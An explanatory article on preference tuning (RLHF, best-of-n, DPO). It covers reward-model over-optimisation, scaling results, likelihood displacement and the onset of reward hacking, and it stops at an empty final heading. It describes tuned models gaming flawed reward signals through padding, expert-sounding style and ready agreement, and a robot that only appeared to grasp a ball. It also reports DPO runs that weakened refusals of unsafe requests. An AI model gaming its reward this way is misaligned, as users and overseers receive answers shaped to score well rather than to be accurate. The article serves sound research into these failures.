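# How preference tuning from human feedback fails: over-optimisation, lost accuracy and societal bias

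## How does preference tuning turn human judgements into a trained model?

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer shows people two answers to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to score well on those predictions. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to many kinds of requests in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's labellers preferred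 the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but did not have the extra training.

Researchers have studied this method's failures for several years. A model can drift towards answers that the predicting network scores highly but people do not like. It can become less accurate, or less well calibrated, so that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Tuning can also pass on societal biases that affect how the model describes or serves different groups of people. These failures stem from a training signal that records which answer someone preferred but not why.

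### From raw text to a pair of answers

The running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Given a question that asks for a name, the pretrained model puts some probability on every possible continuation, including the right name, an outdated name, a second question and the opening of a news article. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not enough. If half the population believes a misconception, a good model should know about the belief, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers about the subject.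 The later stages of training select which of the model's possible responses it should give.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The model learns to answer questions in a suitable style, but good demonstrations are expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct version to copy. Most people find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one.

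The developer has the SFT model produce two answers and asks an annotator to choose between them. In the PRISM example, one answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of the model's last update, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. PRISM draws its answers from different models, here Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4, whereas in the standard pipeline both come from the model being trained. The prompt, both answers and a label marking the preferred one go into the training data.

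InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts. A labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also prioritised helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations, so the model was trained to a slightly different standard from the one used to evaluate it.

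### Turning choices into a score

The developer next builds a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. The developer usually copies the SFT model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs the score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

To connect scores with choices, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

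$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

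$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability. Since the reward has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that one score per answer suits everyone. A gap of 1 is equally consistent with each person leaning mildly towards the first answer and with 73% of people always wanting it while 27% never do. Liu and colleagues count this among the main statistical problems of RLHF, because ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward.

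To test how well the fitted score predicts people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, which is roughly as well as one labeller's choice predicts another's. They still predicted the wrong choice in more than a quarter of comparisons.

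### The objective and its ideal solution

In the last stage the language model itself changes. The literature calls it the policy, written $\pi$, because it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the mean reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence takes the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model did, and averages it over the policy's own answers. Its unit here is the nat, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The KL weight β sets the price of each nat, so a smaller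 β means harder optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety. Without it, the policy that maximises reward would give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

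After tuning, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability before tuning times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt $x$ add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to a prompt, each half of the time, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β at 1, the odds of the tuned model giving the higher-scored answer are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to one, so it gives that answer 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose that answer equally often. With β at 0.25, the odds rise to $e^4$, or about 55 to one, and the tuned model gives the higher-scored answer 98% of the time, even though people would still prefer the other answer in 27% of choices under Bradley-Terry.

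Tuning amplifies the reward model's errors in the same way. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, tuning multiplies that answer's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. Even a turn of phrase that the SFT model almost never used can become the standard reply if the reward model scores it highly enough. For example, suppose the SFT model gives one answer once in a thousand tries and a single alternative the other 999 times, and the rare answer's reward is two points higher. After tuning, the rare answer still makes up less than 1% of answers at β = 1, but about 75% at β = 0.25.

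### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

Nobody can apply the exact solution directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it.

The standard RLHF algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games. In RLHF, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%, in one round. On seven robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, the version with the 20% clip averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit averaged −0.39. Clipping discourages large changes from the previous round's policy, while the KL penalty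 discourages the policy from moving too far from the reference model overall. InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model alone graded the answers.

Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The developer draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the method's KL distance from the reference model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. This is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, close to the 0.60 of the 98-to-2 example, and only about 10 for best-of-60,000. The distance grows slowly because best-of-n can only pick from what the reference model already produces. PPO, which builds each update on the last, moves much further from the reference model in KL for a similar gain in reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by KL.

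Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward, namely β times the log of how far tuning has raised or lowered each answer's probability. (The 73-to-27 policy, put through this formula with β at 1, gives back a gap of exactly 1.) The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

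$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

which a developer can minimise on a fixed file of comparisons, with no sampling during training. Each step makes the winner likelier and the loser less likely, and it gives most weight to the pairs that the implied reward still has in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment control, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO.

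DPO is simpler than RLHF, but Liu and colleagues note that, like RLHF, it assumes that each answer has one score and that the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. The two methods are equivalent at the ideal solution, but with limited data their results can differ. Liu and colleagues read recent theory as showing that an explicit reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are somewhat wrong.

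### Human comparisons in current training

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from human rankings, but developers now use other sources as well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons, usually following written guidelines. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that post-training (everything after pretraining) has grown to include such checks, and that learning from preferences alone also improves models' mathematics and coding.

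Developers' own documents show that they still use human preferences. In a May 2025 account, OpenAI said that an April update to ChatGPT's model had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also tests promising models with a small number of users, looking at side-by-side preferences, patterns of use and the same thumbs ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the account's description of an earlier training stage, supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans.

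Anthropic is less specific. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training texts, which could mean judgements by people, by models or by both. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* summarises the company's system card as reporting a mixture of RLHF and RLAIF. Human judgements therefore still influence these models, and OpenAI uses them both as a reward and as a test before release. It is much harder to establish how much they count relative to the other signals, and whether those signals avoid the failures of human preference data is a separate question.

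### What a comparison leaves out

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score measures what people prefer, and preference tuning makes that score a target. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to optimise the score after it has stopped tracking real quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

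The PRISM example shows where the two can diverge. The Ramaphosa answer was right, at least as of the model's last update, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and it recommended checking a source. The annotator's click does not show which of these qualities led to the choice. A reward model that had learned to reward length, or the mere mention of recent sources, would predict this choice as well as one that had learned to reward correct names. More data helps only where it separates these explanations, as when annotators compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. If such pairs are rare, or if annotators themselves pick the long wrong answer, the reward model ends up rewarding length, and the policy update treats that reward like any other.

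The other limit is that the comparisons cover few of the texts a policy could produce. Nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts would come to fewer than 300,000 texts, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of just twenty tokens. That count overstates the problem, because most of those sequences are gibberish that no policy would produce. But the compared texts are not a representative sample of the sensible ones either, since most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the supervised models. Optimisation then shifts the policy towards answers that those models seldom gave, where the reward model has to extrapolate. A developer can collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and fit a new reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent. Between such rounds, the KL penalty is the part of the objective meant to keep the policy near answers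 that people have judged.

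## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against a learned reward?

Over-optimisation is expensive to measure. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout training, so developers need a separate measure of quality to tell when the answers start to get worse, and in RLHF that measure is human judgement. Plotting quality against optimisation takes a very large number of judgements, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly and every new model size or dataset needs its own curve. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human labellers with a model.

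### A reward model in place of the labellers

They used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. They made 100,000 synthetic comparisons by marking whichever of two answers to a prompt had the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n, as a developer would in ordinary RLHF. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model of 1.2 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. Since the gold model could score any answer, they could measure the policy's "true" quality as often as they liked. They set the average score before optimisation to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

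One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. A larger pool contains more good answers but also more that the proxy overrates, and best-of-n keeps the top scorer whatever the reason for its score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

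Results for single prompts were noisy. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose smoothly, peaked and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold reward well if they measured distance by the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

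Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficient $a$ determines the early gain, and $b$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients vary with the method and the proxy.

In an invented example for best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the slope of the curve, $a - 2bd$, reaches zero at $d = a/2b = 2.5$, where the gain is $a^2/4b = 1.25$. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n then converts distances into numbers of draws.

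| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, ten draws per prompt give 72% of the largest gain. Past the peak, the gain shrinks slowly at first, and at 60,000 draws it is only 7% below the maximum. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per prompt, so with numbers like these, extra draws waste computation long before they do serious harm.

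PPO has no such built-in limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward than against KL. Plotted against the proxy reward, RL began with the larger gap between proxy and gold reward but eventually reached a higher gold peak.

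The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to 60,000 draws. The RL formula has weaker support because they chose it after seeing results across the whole range. It also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

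### What moves the peak

A larger proxy gave a higher peak. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across proxy sizes and account for the difference with $b$ alone, which was smaller for larger proxies.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going over the same data four times did not raise it. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of what produced that error.

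Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to over-optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This is surprising, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weak points sooner. The larger policy started from better answers and had less to gain. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, especially for much larger models.

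Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty weights and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A penalised run settled at some distance, with about the same gold reward that an unpenalised run had when it passed that distance. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. In effect, the penalty worked like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy moved without steering it towards better answers. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy down, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some restraint.

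### Why noise alone doesn't produce a fall

The simplest explanation for disappointing results is that the proxy is noisy. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, that both follow normal distributions, and that both average zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

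If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality rises half as much as the score, so selecting harder always helps. Gao and colleagues show that much the same holds for small, bounded errors of any distribution, provided that quality is normally distributed.

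The measured curves turn down, so one of the assumptions must be false. One possibility is that the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors instead of excellent answers. The other possibility is that the errors depend on the answer, and get worse in the region that optimisation pushes the policy towards.

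Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They use a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. The noise just described is *regressional* Goodhart. In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship holds among the answers people compared but not outside them. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

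They infer from the shape of the curves, without testing it separately, that regressional effects explain why the gold reward rises less steeply than the proxy reward from the start, and that extremal effects explain most of $b$, and so most of the fall in gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues isolated the extremal effect in an experiment. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built an artificial proxy that agreed exactly with the true reward except on the proxy's highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. When the reversal covered only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule that does not always pick the top scorer beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onwards.

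When a proxy picks the best of several draws, the chance that the winner comes from the top 5% of answers by proxy score is 23% with five draws and 92% with fifty. A proxy can therefore judge the other 95% of answers perfectly and still mislead almost every time with fifty draws, because the winner usually comes from the 5% it misjudges. A reward model's average accuracy on held-out comparisons, the figure developers usually quote, gives little weight to that 5%.

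### How far more comparisons raise the ceiling

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September 2026 paper by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

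Two separate limits lie behind the formula. The KL budget supplies one: in their model a policy that stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can't gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers. The data supply the other. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and contains no information about the rest, so an answer from outside the set will on average be of average quality. The best that any policy can do is to pick the best of the answers in the set. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected maximum of $N$ draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Together these give

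$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that suitably chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of this bound, even with noisy labels.

They again used a gold reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which allowed datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached for any value of n.

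For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. The fit was nearly as good when best-of-n was replaced by an approximation to the ideal RLHF solution, which reweights the sampled answers by the exponential of their scores. The fit dropped to about 95 or 96% when noise changed a third of the labels, which is closer to the disagreement among human labellers.

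When data is the limit, this means sharply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{13.8}{9.2}} = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$$

A hundred times as much data gives about 22% more improvement and justifies a KL budget only 4.6 nats larger, because the budget should increase by the same amount as $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one adds mostly risk.

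The 22% figure ignores constants. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, so that $p = 0.01$, the upper bound rises by 37% instead. The experiments don't fully settle the formula either. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to $\log M$, without the square root, fitted almost as well (99.0%) and did very slightly better with noisy labels. Under that rule, the same hundredfold increase would bring a 50% rise. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. A million comparisons is also more than the largest dataset in the experiment contained.

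The formula describes how high the peak can be but doesn't predict what happens past it. In the idealised model, performance under a well-built proxy reaches a ceiling but doesn't fall. Every result also comes from choosing among sampled answers or reweighting them. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels, and they name both as next steps.

### DPO over-optimises too

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. One of the usual explanations for over-optimisation, that a reward model has to judge unfamiliar text, therefore doesn't apply in its ordinary form.

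They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Each method applies a different loss to the same quantity, the margin $m$, which is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected one's.

| Method | Loss | Effect of a larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | always lowers the loss, by less and less |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | raises the loss once $m$ is above 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | makes no difference once $m$ is above 1 |

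Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of the KL weight β for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then declined. Under loose KL constraints, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and more training made them worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. This fits its loss, which pulls the margin back towards a target instead of rewarding ever-larger margins. SLiC's loss goes flat at the same target, but it did about as badly as DPO, so removing the incentive for larger margins was not enough without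 that pull.

Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted them about equally well. The results support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which equation is right.

These methods also make it hard to tell from training statistics when a model is getting worse. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and how accurately its implied reward ranked the two answers in each pair. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no better a guide, since a model can improve steadily at the training task while its summaries get worse.

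Their explanation is that comparisons leave the policy badly under-determined. Consider a prompt with three possible answers, where one annotator preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody saw the third. Starting from a reference model that treats all three alike, DPO's loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives each of them half the probability, but also of one that gives both zero and always produces the third. Both policies have the same loss because it depends only on the answers in the comparisons. In RLHF, the policy would at least have to produce the third answer during training and receive a score for it. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of moves, and all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences that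 appeared in no comparison.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The same weakness means that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains *relative to* the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose a model gives each of two answers 10% of the time before training, and afterwards gives the preferred one 5% of the time and the rejected one 0.1%. The loss has fallen because the odds between them have moved from even to 50 to 1, but the model now gives the preferred answer half as often, and about 15 percentage points of probability have gone to answers that nobody compared.

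Several groups noticed this pattern in real training runs, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training examples. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and studied where the probability goes. They simplified the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers and trained three models with DPO to prefer one word to another. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

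| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

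The change in the top row is harmless, since the new answer means the same as the old one. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. Training a model to choose "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

The cause lies in how a language model represents words. Each token $z$ has a vector $u_z$, and the model favours tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as its internal state. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of the one-token case, training changes the log-probability of every other token $z$ at a rate proportional to

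$$\langle u_z,\; u_w - u_l \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all of them, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the subtraction cancels what they share, including much of what makes both of them negative. The direction that remains may have little to do with "No", and "Yes" can happen to lie along it. The more alike the two answers are, the worse the problem. For longer answers Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations, and it correctly ranked subsets of training data by how much displacement they caused. A simple count of the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not.

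Pairs of similar answers are common in practice, and training on them can seriously weaken a model's safety. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model generated both answers to every request, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe requests in the training set, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates on held-out requests dropped by similar amounts.

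Razin and colleagues avoided the damage by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, and refusal rates then rose as intended. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals by less.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability can be harmless. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has usually just been trained on the preferred answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. In their summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell, and declined only later. Razin and colleagues agree that this displacement is probably harmless in much general-purpose tuning, given how well DPO often works. To tell whether a fall is harmful, a developer has to check which answers have become more likely, which the loss doesn't measure.

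### How general is the curve?

Optimising harder against a flawed proxy doesn't always make a model's answers worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising it harder never hurts. Errors matter when they change which answers rank highest. Wahi also argues that a policy's distance from its starting point doesn't by itself determine its risk. A policy can move far while staying in regions where the proxy is accurate, or move slightly and reach a nearby flaw.

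Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline throughout, or decline and then recover. They present a theorem that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They describe the result as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem allows for steady improvement.

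The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers have a true reward of 1 if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with fifty and nearly 1 with ten thousand, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality itself turns at most once as the proxy score increases, which is plausible for an average over many prompts but not guaranteed. A developer who sees quality drop can't be certain that more optimisation would make it worse still, but it would be rash to rely on a recovery.

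In the experiments with trained language models, the hump is nonetheless the usual finding, across PPO, best-of-n and the DPO family. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results on a second task, answering questions with the help of web pages. All these experiments used a model to judge true quality. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, Aouad and colleagues a 70-billion-parameter one, Rafailov and colleagues GPT-4, and Khalaf and colleagues a reward model trained on human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues cite the AlpacaFarm project for user studies of over-optimisation, so the evidence isn't wholly synthetic, although the precise curves and coefficients are.

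Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. An early RLHF experiment showed this second gap when human raters rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes, particularly when both come from the same family, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Shared mistakes don't register as over-optimisation, so the decline could well begin earlier with human judges.

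The riddle about holes and water is a small example of this. At 30,000 draws, the answer the proxy scored highest was about a pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge".

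## Which flaws in reward models and human raters do tuned models exploit?

Over-optimisation curves measure how much quality a policy loses, but they do not identify the behaviour that earns it reward. Usually the policy writes longer answers, adds bullet points, sounds more expert or agrees more readily. Some of these habits score well because the reward model learned the wrong pattern from its data. Others do because human raters liked them too, and a reward model that matched the raters more closely would reward them just as much.

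### How a correlation becomes a rule

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that only counted words would then predict 70% of their choices, almost as many as the 72% that InstructGPT's reward models predicted. Counting words is also far easier to learn than checking facts.

A small calculation shows why the data may not correct this. Let the reward be $r = w_q\,q + w_\ell\,\ell$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $\ell$ its length, each in suitable units. Training depends only on the difference between two answers:

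$$\Delta r = w_q\,\Delta q + w_\ell\,\Delta \ell$$

If the better answer is always longer by a matching amount, then $\Delta q = \Delta \ell$ and the loss depends only on the sum $w_q + w_\ell$. A reward model with a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length then fits the data as well as one with 0.5 on each. The data can determine the two weights separately only if it includes pairs in which $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ differ.

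If a reward model gives length and quality weights of 0.5 each, a policy can raise its reward by making answers longer without making them better. A unit of padding adds as much reward as a unit of real improvement, and padding is much easier to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls traits like length "survivor features", because they survive the compression of many human criteria into a single score.

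### Changing one feature at a time

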